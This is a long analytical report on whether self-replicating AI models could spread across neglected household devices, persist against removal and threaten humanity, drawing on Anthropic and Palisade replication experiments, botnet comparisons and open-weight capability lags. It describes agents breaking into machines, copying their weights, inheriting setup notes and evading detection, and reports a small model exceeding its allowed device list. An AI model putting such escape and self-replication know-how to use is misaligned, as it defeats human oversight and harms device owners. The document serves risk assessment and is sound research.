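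In 2024, it was unclear whether AI models could replicate themselves. Segerie reported that GPT-4 could do a few of the necessary tasks, but not robustly. By 2026, agents in Palisade Research's experiment were copying themselves across deliberately vulnerable computers, so replication now looks easier to achieve. Ngo's point that there is a gap between replication and takeover still holds.

### Whether selection would make the copies more dangerous

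Segerie argues that natural selection turns weak copies from a nuisance into a threat. Copies that are better at avoiding removal leave more descendants, so the population gets harder to remove even if nobody intends it. Grey and Segerie add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that copies that earn money more efficiently would also outcompete the rest, and that this could produce AI systems optimised for survival and spread rather than for human values.

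The idea draws on a broader argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that this argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Hendrycks is writing about AI that people develop in competition with each other, and those developers can choose to keep the obedient models, much as breeders keep the tame animals. Nobody would make that choice among escaped copies, so the worry about selection is easier to defend in their case.

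Natural selection requires three conditions, named by the biologist Richard Lewontin, which *The Selfish Machine* lists as variation in traits, heritability of those traits, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on them. Exact copies of a weights file don't vary. If a copy on a forgotten TV box outlasts one on an office laptop, that is because of where it landed, and its descendants don't inherit that advantage. As *Darwin's LLMs* notes, not all replicators lead to natural selection. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, by LaBar, Adami and Hintze, gives computer viruses as an apparent example of replicators that can't evolve. Later versions of the Conficker worm came from the people who wrote it, not from mutation.

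An AI agent has more ways to vary than an ordinary virus. It could retrain a small part of its weights if it found a machine with enough memory. It could also rewrite the instructions and scripts that are copied with the weights, which would take less computing power, and each new copy would inherit the changes. The selection argument depends on small models being able to make such changes without breaking themselves, which is an empirical question.

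Another common objection is that evolution is slow. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* accepts that evolution is a crude algorithm that took about four billion years to produce humans, but argues that it is a physical process and not just code running inside a computer. Its speed depends on what has to evolve. Suppose one copy in a million has a trait that lets it leave 10% more descendants per generation than the others. Half the population would have the trait after about 145 generations, or about 14 months if a generation takes three days. A useful trait that already exists can therefore spread quickly, but a complicated new ability could take far longer to appear by chance.

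Ngo made a similar objection, and Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie said the improvements would come mainly from open-source programmers, who would keep finding ways to shrink models and run them across many machines. That is plausible, but it replaces selection among escaped copies with human work that would improve everyone's models, including the defenders'.

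Selection also may not favour the traits people fear. Segerie expected it to push persistent agents "toward a full takeover eventually", but also cited a simulation in which evolving programs learned to play dead to avoid elimination, which would do little to help an AI take over. On household machines, a copy that used less memory and sent less data would be harder to notice, and a 3 GB model can copy itself five times as fast as a 15 GB one. Selection might therefore favour smaller, less capable models. Similarly, in a 1967 experiment, biologists repeatedly copied a virus's genetic material in test tubes. After 74 transfers it had lost 83% of its length, because shorter strands copied faster.

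Stored weights don't evolve, because they don't reproduce. The persistence argument often combines the abilities of a large stored model with the adaptability of small running ones, but no copy on scattered hardware has both. A caretaker could connect the two, but the danger would then come from the large model once it reached a data centre.

### From "cannot be eradicated" to "can threaten humanity"

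Segerie conceded in the discussion that a persistent AI is not automatically an existential threat. People might be stuck forever with something like ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity and that made no progress. Segerie called that prospect "not existential, but pretty annoying", but expected some people to die. Ngo answered that such harm would be tiny compared with the benefits of AI. Another commenter thought that replicating AI could wreck the digital world, including banking and cryptography, but that extinction would require more steps.

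The usual argument for expecting regrowth is that anything possible will happen given enough time. If the chance of a dangerous regrowth is 1% every year, the chance of at least one is 39% over 50 years and approaches certainty over longer periods. But it approaches certainty only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink too fast. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year, as defences improve and the old model goes out of date, the total chance never reaches 5%, however long the copies last.

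The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth step, that conditions may improve for the survivors, and persistence does not establish that step. Better home computers would help the copies, though better AI would help people find them. An early outbreak might also make later ones less dangerous. One commenter asked whether the first replicating AI might be a valuable warning shot, since people could learn from it before anything worse appeared.

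The best reason to think that conditions could improve for the copies is that governments might halt work at the leading labs because the newest models were unsafe, while escaped copies that could improve themselves might keep going. Segerie raised this possibility, and Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle any rogue AIs. Other participants were less sure, because a mostly autonomous AI doesn't need employees or large visible buildings and so could be harder to find than a lab. One of them estimated that fairly powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work.

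This danger doesn't require the copies to overpower anyone while they are weak, but it does require them to become more capable during the pause. Small models that could only copy themselves would be no further ahead when it ended. Segerie didn't claim to know whether the copies would improve, how quickly, or whether their progress would level off. In a reply to Jonathan Claybrough, Segerie listed questions the original post had deliberately left out, including whether the growth would be exponential and whether people would react before the point of no return.

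## What Anthropic measured on cheap household devices

Segerie's open questions are hard to settle by argument, but Zhou and Freeman have tested what small models do on cheap hardware. They work at Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behaviour, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. They wanted to know whether a model could find vulnerable devices, install itself on them, run there and keep spreading without human help. They tested some parts of this process separately and estimated the rest.

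| Test | Model | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on household devices | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 real Android TV boxes | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Setting up inference on unfamiliar machines | A 9-billion-parameter model | 9 types of hardware | Worked on 8 types |
| Setting up inference with notes from earlier copies | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Not one fixed device | Success rose from 45% to 61–84% |
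| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2, a much larger model | 8 emulated Android devices | Reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |

No single model did everything in the table. The model that ran on the TV boxes didn't copy anything, and the model that managed the copying is far too large to run on them.

### Running a model on 15 television boxes

The boxes ran Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Google that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 13 GB, which is too much for three of the boxes to hold together. Split across the 15 boxes, the model produced a token about every 2.6 seconds.

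That comes to about 33,700 tokens a day, or some 25,000 English words. The boxes produced fewer than 18 words a minute, while people talk at around 150. But the boxes can run nonstop, and most people say perhaps 15,000 words a day, so the boxes would produce more in a full day. A task of 100,000 tokens would take them about three days.

The boxes were probably slow because of their weak chips, not the network. If they worked as a chain on one local network, the hops would have taken only a small part of the 2.6 seconds per token. Moving them to 15 different homes, with 50 milliseconds per hop, would add 0.75 seconds per token and lower the speed to about 0.3 tokens a second. Even then, the chips would cause most of the delay, whereas with gaming cards most of it comes from the connections.

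This result supports the weakness claim as far as speed goes. It also removes one possible objection to the persistence claim, that household devices can't run a useful model at all. *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a detailed account of the study from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, points out that slowness alone doesn't stop a program that may run in the background for a long time.

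A smaller model can be much faster because it needs only one device. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of this a week after the Anthropic post. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that was already running part of the house. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the 15 boxes. The computer kept doing its normal job, so an owner might not notice a model like that.

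It was also unreliable. Saxton told it to control only three devices and refuse requests for any others, but it produced a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. It passed six of eight checks overall. Saxton also had a 4-billion-parameter version ready, but it needed about 3.6 GB and the computer had only 3 GB to spare. The test consisted of six prompts on one machine and didn't involve replication. Still, it illustrates the problem for a scattered AI, since the model that fitted easily on one cheap device couldn't follow a short list.

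### Setting up on unfamiliar machines

According to 爱范儿, setting up inference on a new device is the most underrated part of replication. The model has to choose software that suits the device's processor, find compatible versions and deal with whatever errors that machine produces, and the attempt fails if it makes a mistake it can't fix.

An ordinary worm works only on the systems its author prepared it for. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI worm could work out unfamiliar devices for itself. In their test, a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The hardware ranged from the Jetson Nano, a small board popular with robotics hobbyists, to Macs and the RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card.

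This result probably supports the persistence claim more than any other. If copies can run on many kinds of machine, an update that removes them from one kind won't remove them from the others. However, several of the machines were far better than a TV box. At 4 bits, the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model take up 4.5 GB, so a single 4 GB box can't hold them.

An AI that can get a model running on most types of machine may still fail often. In a related test, the researchers gave new copies of Qwen3.5-9B the code, the software environment and short notes from the previous copy on what earlier copies had tried and which approaches had failed. The first generation, which had nothing to inherit, succeeded in 45% of its attempts at setting up inference. According to 爱范儿, the success rate had risen to between 61% and 84% after six generations.

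This is an example of the inherited changes that the argument about natural selection depends on. But the improvement in this test came from keeping records, and nobody reports that the copies competed or that the worse ones died out. The test also measured only one skill, and getting better at installing software doesn't make a model better at hiding or earning money.

The researchers also let small models ask a stronger frontier model for help, but this made little difference. The small models often didn't know what to ask. If that holds more widely, a weak copy couldn't make up for its weakness just by asking a better model questions.

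### Spreading through an emulated network

For the copying test, the researchers set up eight cloud machines running software that imitates an Android device. A firewall cut this network off from the outside. They planted an AI worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can also complete the cycle. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 among the models in the experiments.

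Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only 36% of the time. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better, and larger models often have an advantage here.

爱范儿 also shows a harder layout with 17 machines, in which one machine connected two groups of eight. The worm started in one group and had to reach the connecting machine, then search from there for the second group. Real networks often have such divisions, so this would be a more realistic test of spreading, but the outlet gives no success rate.

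The researchers made the copying test easier in several ways. For example, the emulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the worm didn't have to break in. They therefore call the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that the simplified tests left out some security steps.

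GLM-5.2, the model directing the copying, also ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. The working models it set up on them must therefore have been smaller. GLM-5.2 could spread a model through a network, but it did not persist there by copying itself onto the devices. This is a serious limit, because shutting down that one server would have stopped the worm from making any more decisions.

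Kurtzer's criticism rests partly on these limits. Nolan reports that Kurtzer noted that the researchers' testing software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread and deliberately left access to the target machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote, adding that it still failed to demonstrate the headline claim.

He is right that nobody showed a small model breaking into real devices and copying itself across them. His point about the instructions is weaker. It matters to whether an AI would try to spread on its own initiative, but the study tested whether one could, and a criminal could give a model the same instruction. His objections also don't challenge the hardware results, in which a 9-billion-parameter model set up inference on eight types of machine and a larger one ran on real TV boxes.

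The Dispute Index lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register among other critics who made similar points, while the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. In Japan, クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) reported the complaint that Anthropic was stoking fear, and described such doubts as coming up with every warning. Anthropic's motives don't change the measurements, but they are a reason to keep those measurements separate from the researchers' predictions.

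Saxton quotes the post as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". 爱范儿 reports that the post also draws a comparison with the coding agents of early 2024, which could do very little reliably but showed signs of life.

### How fast the copies would multiply

To estimate how fast a worm would spread on real TV boxes, the researchers combined the boxes' speed with the amount of computing needed for each setup. According to 爱范儿, they concluded that Qwen3.5-9B would need about 28 to 51 hours to set up inference once. On a TV box, nearly all of that time goes into producing tokens, which a data-centre chip could do in minutes or hours. Sending the weights takes much less time, with a 4.5 GB file arriving in half an hour at 20 megabits a second.

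If every copy makes one new copy in that time and nobody removes any, the population doubles every 1.2 to 2.1 days. Failed attempts slow it down. Suppose that a failure takes as long as a success and that the copy then tries again. The doubling time is then

doubling time = setup time × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + success rate)

The population would double every 2.2 to 4 days at the first generation's 45% success rate, and every 1.3 to 2.4 days at the 84% that some later generations reached. This calculation leaves out the time needed to find and enter new devices, but it shows why Zhou and Freeman speak of a doubling time of days. By comparison, the Slammer worm of 2003, which contained no AI, at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

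Doubling every few days is slow for a worm but fast compared with how quickly people usually deal with neglected household devices. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which would take three to ten weeks at the rates above if nothing got in the way. Defenders would have time to react if they noticed the worm early and could reach the infected devices.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high if copies don't have to work out each setup from scratch. A copy that had succeeded on one model of TV box could reuse the result on identical boxes, as the later generations did with inherited code. The worm would then spread faster, but it would behave more like ordinary malware, which relies on a fixed procedure.

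The estimate could also be much too low. The 26-billion-parameter model ran on 15 boxes, so a new copy would need 15 more. If each box took 28 hours to set up and the existing copy set them up one at a time, making one new copy would take more than two weeks. The number of copies can double in days only if one setup covers the whole group or the later boxes go much faster than the first. No one has yet shown a model assembling such a group by itself.

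### How much a large swarm could do

The researchers used Kimwolf to estimate the size of a large swarm. Kimwolf is a botnet, a network of compromised devices under one controller, and it had infected more than 2 million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. It was ordinary malware run by people, but it proves that someone can take over that many devices. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) is right, at least in this respect, to call the threat "less novel than it seems".

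With 15 boxes per copy, 2 million boxes would hold about 133,000 copies of the model if every box were switched on. Stanciuc and 爱范儿 both say the boxes together would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. One H100 therefore has the computing power of about 50,000 boxes, and five ordinary data-centre servers with eight H100s each would match the whole botnet.

Kimwolf has the computing power of 40 H100 chips, which is less than three millionths of the world's stock of AI chips, probably well over 15 million H100-equivalents. At $2 an hour per chip, a criminal could rent the same power for about $1,900 a day. The 40-chip figure is the most reassuring number in the study for anyone worried that a scattered AI could overpower defenders who have data centres. A botnet 100 times larger than Kimwolf would still have the power of only 4,000 chips.

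Together, 133,000 copies running at 0.39 tokens a second each would write about 4.5 billion tokens a day, roughly as many words as 225,000 people speak in a day. That would be plenty for sending personalised scam messages or trying passwords in many places. But each copy would take three days to finish a task of 100,000 tokens, and none would be smarter than a 26-billion-parameter model.

A botnet also has memory and internet connections. Two million boxes with 4 GB each have 8 million GB of memory in total, 2,500 times as much as 40 H100s. That memory is useful for storing a model, even though the boxes are poorly suited to running one. Their 2 million internet connections matter because botnets do harm today mainly by flooding websites with traffic, which takes very little computing. An AI worm on these boxes could do serious harm that way even if it weren't good at anything else.

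*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. A Kimwolf-sized swarm of today's small models would seem to fit that description. The paper's greater concern is a catastrophically dangerous model getting loose. It argues that such a model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, which would be very different from a collection of TV boxes.

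### When the two conditions might meet

A replicator on household devices needs a model that is small enough to fit on them and capable enough to carry out the whole replication process. The researchers put the size limit at about 30 billion parameters, spread over several devices. In October 2026, the models that were capable enough were too large to fit.

Zhou and Freeman expect this to change as small open-weight models improve. They took GLM-5.2 as the standard for being capable enough and expect small models to match it by about the end of 2026, with small replicators that "may be possible soon after". They based this forecast on how fast small models had been improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. According to 爱范儿, small models had been gaining 13.7 points a year. At that rate, a model five points behind GLM-5.2 would catch up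 in four to five months.

Anthropic calls the date a rough estimate. It depends on the trend and on how capable a model must be to replicate in the real world. GLM-5.2 passed a test in which the devices were open and a separate server ran the model. If real-world replication needs a model that scores ten points higher, the date moves about nine months later, and if it needs 20 points more, a year and a half later. The experiment's simplifications therefore make the projected date too early by an unknown amount, but small models would still reach the required score if they keep improving at that rate.

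A general score may also be a poor guide to this task. Two models can have the same score even though one is much worse at long tasks that require recovering from its own mistakes, and those are the tasks that small models failed in the experiments. But a small model trained specifically for replication might succeed with a lower general score than GLM-5.2 has. The inherited notes improved one part of the task without any training.

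Anyone with a similar emulated network can easily check the projection by running new small models through the same test. A more convincing test would run the directing model on the devices, require it to get past ordinary security, and make it set up each new copy across several real TV boxes at their real speed. If small models passed the current test but kept failing this harder one, Kurtzer's objection would look stronger.

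## How soon small hardware catches up with the strongest models

Anthropic's forecast for household devices depends on small models continuing to improve quickly. If they do, much of the weakness of scattered hardware is temporary, because home computers will eventually do what now takes a data centre. Estimates of how long that will take depend on which abilities are tested and how.

### What one gaming card can run

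In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card matched the strongest models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

To decide which models fit on a consumer graphics card, the researchers allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for the weights, then added memory for about 8,000 tokens of text and for other software. That gave a limit of about 40 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 28 billion on the older RTX 4090. They drew one trend line through the scores of the best models under the limit and another through the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

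| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

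The three shorter lags are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to late 2026, includes no newer study of gaming cards, but scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored about 147. So the lag for a model that could fit on one gaming card was still around ten months, though uncertainty in the scores means the lag could be several months shorter or longer.

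### Open-weight models of any size

Most of the best open-weight models are too large for a gaming card, but developers can use them to train smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model had been required to score higher, the lag would have been six months. The lag also varies by model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

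All these comparisons rely largely on public benchmarks. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, on purpose or by accident, whereas the organisers of a private benchmark keep its questions secret. In 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each score, they measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached it. The lag was about 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

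The private figure could be too high. Testers often run open models through outside companies, and mistakes in the setup can lower the scores. Developers of closed models have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests. Still, the difference between the public and private figures is what you would expect if open developers tune their models to public tests. Nobody has measured whether the same ratio holds for models that fit on one gaming card, but if it did, their lag would be about 11 to 22 months instead of 6 to 12.

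Hacking ability matters more to a scattered AI than science exam scores do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the longer attacks. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. However, GLM-5.2 had not yet matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that made an unusually large jump in April 2026.

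### Abilities that may lag more than test scores

A small model has fewer parameters to store facts. It can learn a general method for solving equations and still lack the default password of an obscure router. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A model with internet access can look facts up, but it first has to recognise that it needs them, and reading the results takes time on a slow device.

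Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 99.5%, and neither can correct its mistakes. The first has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and the second about 138, though their scores on a test of single steps would differ by only half a percentage point. A small model can therefore come very close to a large one on a benchmark and still be far behind at work that takes many hours.

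AISI's results fit this explanation. One of its simulated attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. But AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because there were few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of the task.

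Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes the lag in everyday use. Ellis runs a small software business and used Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters on an expensive workstation card. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis couldn't trust the models to work unsupervised because they invented facts and got stuck in endless loops. Both problems were worst when the models were quantised to fit on a consumer card. This is one person's experience, but it matters here because a copy on a stranger's computer would have nobody to step in, as Ellis could, when it got stuck.

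The strongest models aren't fully reliable either. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, researchers gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. If a small model matches either score in a year or two, that won't prove it can run for months without help.

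### How fast the cost falls

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but less than 5-fold a year after two years.

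Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, and cites research that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark but only a 3.2-fold fall on another.

These figures overstate the benefit to scattered hardware. Prices fall partly because companies compete and buy better chips, neither of which helps a copy on an old television box. That copy benefits only if developers make models that need less memory or do less arithmetic.

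*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones. Puri, a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, used public leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a 30-billion-parameter model could match a trillion-parameter one after about 18 months.

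That extrapolation is shaky because the tenfold figure is for a fairly low score, 35%, on a leaderboard that closed in early 2025. But it agrees with a forecast in Osman's conference talk *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so that would be the end of 2027 at the earliest, about a year later than Anthropic's researchers expect small models to reach that level.

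### How capability moves into small models

The most direct method is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on many answers written by a large one. DeepSeek did this with R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on MATH, a set of math problems, compared with 97% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 62%, and R1 scored 72%.

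Shrinking the model further did much more damage, though it kept much of its skill at standard problems. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% on MATH, but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it scored 29%, compared with 80% for R1.

Distillation needs little data, about 4 billion tokens in R1's case. But Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of abilities. If the largest frontier models have 5 trillion parameters, a 40-billion-parameter model is 125 times smaller. Distillation alone probably can't fit all their abilities onto a gaming card, and the rest of the improvement would have to come from better ways of training small models.

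One of these is to train them on more and better text. In 2022, researchers found that a developer with a fixed training budget should use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. That rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. If millions of people will use the model, it makes sense to train a smaller one for much longer. According to Epoch AI, data per parameter has roughly tripled each year since 2022, and developers have trained recent open models on 20 times as much as the rule suggests. For a 30-billion-parameter model, that is about 12 trillion tokens. Developers also filter out poor text and add examples written by stronger models.

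Most of the catching up has come from better models. Quantisation helps too, but developers can't repeat the cut from 16 bits to 4 every year. Home hardware also helps, but it improves slowly. The memory on Nvidia's top gaming card grew by a third between 2022 and 2025, from 24 GB to 32 GB.

All these methods require someone to make a new model. Copies of an AI already running on scattered machines don't improve when a developer releases a better model, unless they replace their weights with the new ones. How fast small hardware catches up also depends on what companies publish. Epoch AI notes that some companies have wavered over open releases and that frontier developers could keep their best models to themselves, which would make distillation harder. If companies stopped releasing weights, scattered hardware might stop catching up, except through leaks or private work.

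### Longer reasoning on slow machines

A model can also give better answers by writing out more reasoning before it replies. It can try a method, check the result and start again if the method fails. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer. A small model that reasons at length can beat a much larger one that answers immediately.

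Small models therefore gain a lot from writing more tokens, which scattered hardware does slowly. Epoch AI found that the average length of a reasoning model's output was growing fivefold a year, and that some models averaged 20,000 tokens. A 15 GB model on one RTX 5090 could write that many tokens in under three minutes. The 15 television boxes that Anthropic's researchers linked together would need about 14 hours.

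The difference is larger for agents. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack. An agent usually reads most of its tokens, which is faster than writing them. But if a model wrote a tenth of the 100 million, the gaming card would need at least 23 hours and the television boxes nearly ten months. Over ten months, the owner of the target network might replace many of the machines on it.

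Long reasoning also takes up memory. Epoch AI estimates that a typical model of the time would need about 16 GB to hold 20,000 tokens of text, compared with 7 GB for 8,000. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would shrink from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, although newer designs need less memory for text. So the lag is probably longer on cheap household devices, where long reasoning is barely practical, than on the gaming cards Epoch AI measured.

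### Harm that takes little computing power

A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Puri argues that governments have focused too much on computing power as a measure of risk. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model would fall well below the threshold even if it could do things that only frontier models could do a year earlier.

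Puri estimated how much computing power an attacker needs by breaking down real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images into the texts, images and recordings that someone would have to produce. He measured how much work an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, had to do to generate each type, then varied assumptions such as message length. A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip was enough for most versions of the attacks. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for all of them.

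Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit strict enough to stop the attacks would also block ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured such uses too, including predicting the structure of proteins and transcribing phone calls, and all of them took more computing power than the attacks.

Puri argues that an attack can do great damage even if limited computing power keeps it small. The simulated disinformation campaign, based on automated accounts that posted about Brexit, involved only 50,000 to 100,000 posts. The study offers weaker evidence on whether the models are good enough. It measured the computing power needed to produce the material, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out these campaigns successfully.

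A person also runs each simulated campaign. The study supports the claim that small models can help criminals do serious harm, but it doesn't test whether copies without an operator could do the same, let alone overpower anyone.

### When it matters that defenders are ahead

The usual reply to this evidence is that defenders' models improve too. If the lag stayed at one year, the scattered copies would keep improving but never catch up, and if AI progress sped up, the same lag would mean a wider gap in ability.

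This reply works only when the danger depends on a relative threshold, meaning that the AI has to be better than whatever its opponents are using. Examples are trading against banks, breaking into a well-defended network and overpowering a government. If the threshold is absolute, the AI only has to be good enough for the task, however good other models are, so the lag of small hardware just delays the danger by a fixed time.

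Biological weapons are the clearest example of an absolute threshold. Puri notes that using AI to design and release a pathogen may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population. If a model can give someone the knowledge they lack, better models in data centres don't take that knowledge away. Those better models can help detect an outbreak or develop treatments, but clinical trials and manufacturing still take time. The person would also need a laboratory and materials, so restricting access to those may do more good than having a stronger model.

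Cybersecurity falls somewhere in between. Better models help defenders find flaws first, but the fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each, even though it was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking.

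The capability a model needs to copy itself onto neglected devices, such as old television boxes, depends less on how strong the best models are, because no frontier model is protecting those devices. The lag between small hardware and the strongest models is therefore much stronger evidence that scattered copies couldn't overpower humanity than that they couldn't persist.

Defenders can use the lag even where it only delays the danger. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders who have the stronger models can prepare. They can fix flaws in software that gets regular updates, but not in neglected devices.

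## Whether scattered copies could spread and outlast removal

Whether an AI could last on neglected devices depends on how fast its copies replicate and how fast people remove them. The reproduction number, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, combines these rates into the average number of new copies each copy makes before it stops running. The population grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below one, even if some copies are still spreading.

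Experiments since 2025 have measured how well models can copy themselves. For removal, the best evidence comes from ordinary malware on household devices.

### Models that copied themselves

In 2025, researchers in China told 32 AI systems to make working copies of themselves, and 11 succeeded. The systems already had access to the machine where the copy would run, so they didn't have to break in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 70% of its attempts under these conditions.

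In the Palisade Research experiment, Air and colleagues added a break-in. They put an agent in one isolated environment on a server and a website with a security flaw in another. They gave the agent one instruction, to get into the second environment and set up a working copy of a model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered test questions.

| Model directing the attempt | Attempts | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
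|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

These figures leave out the times a model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 27% for the 27-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 122-billion-parameter model.

Breaking into a machine was often easier than leaving a working copy on it. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 attempts but left only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, left 29. Most of that improvement was in copying the weights to the target, which Opus 4 did 8 times and Opus 4.6 did 35 times.

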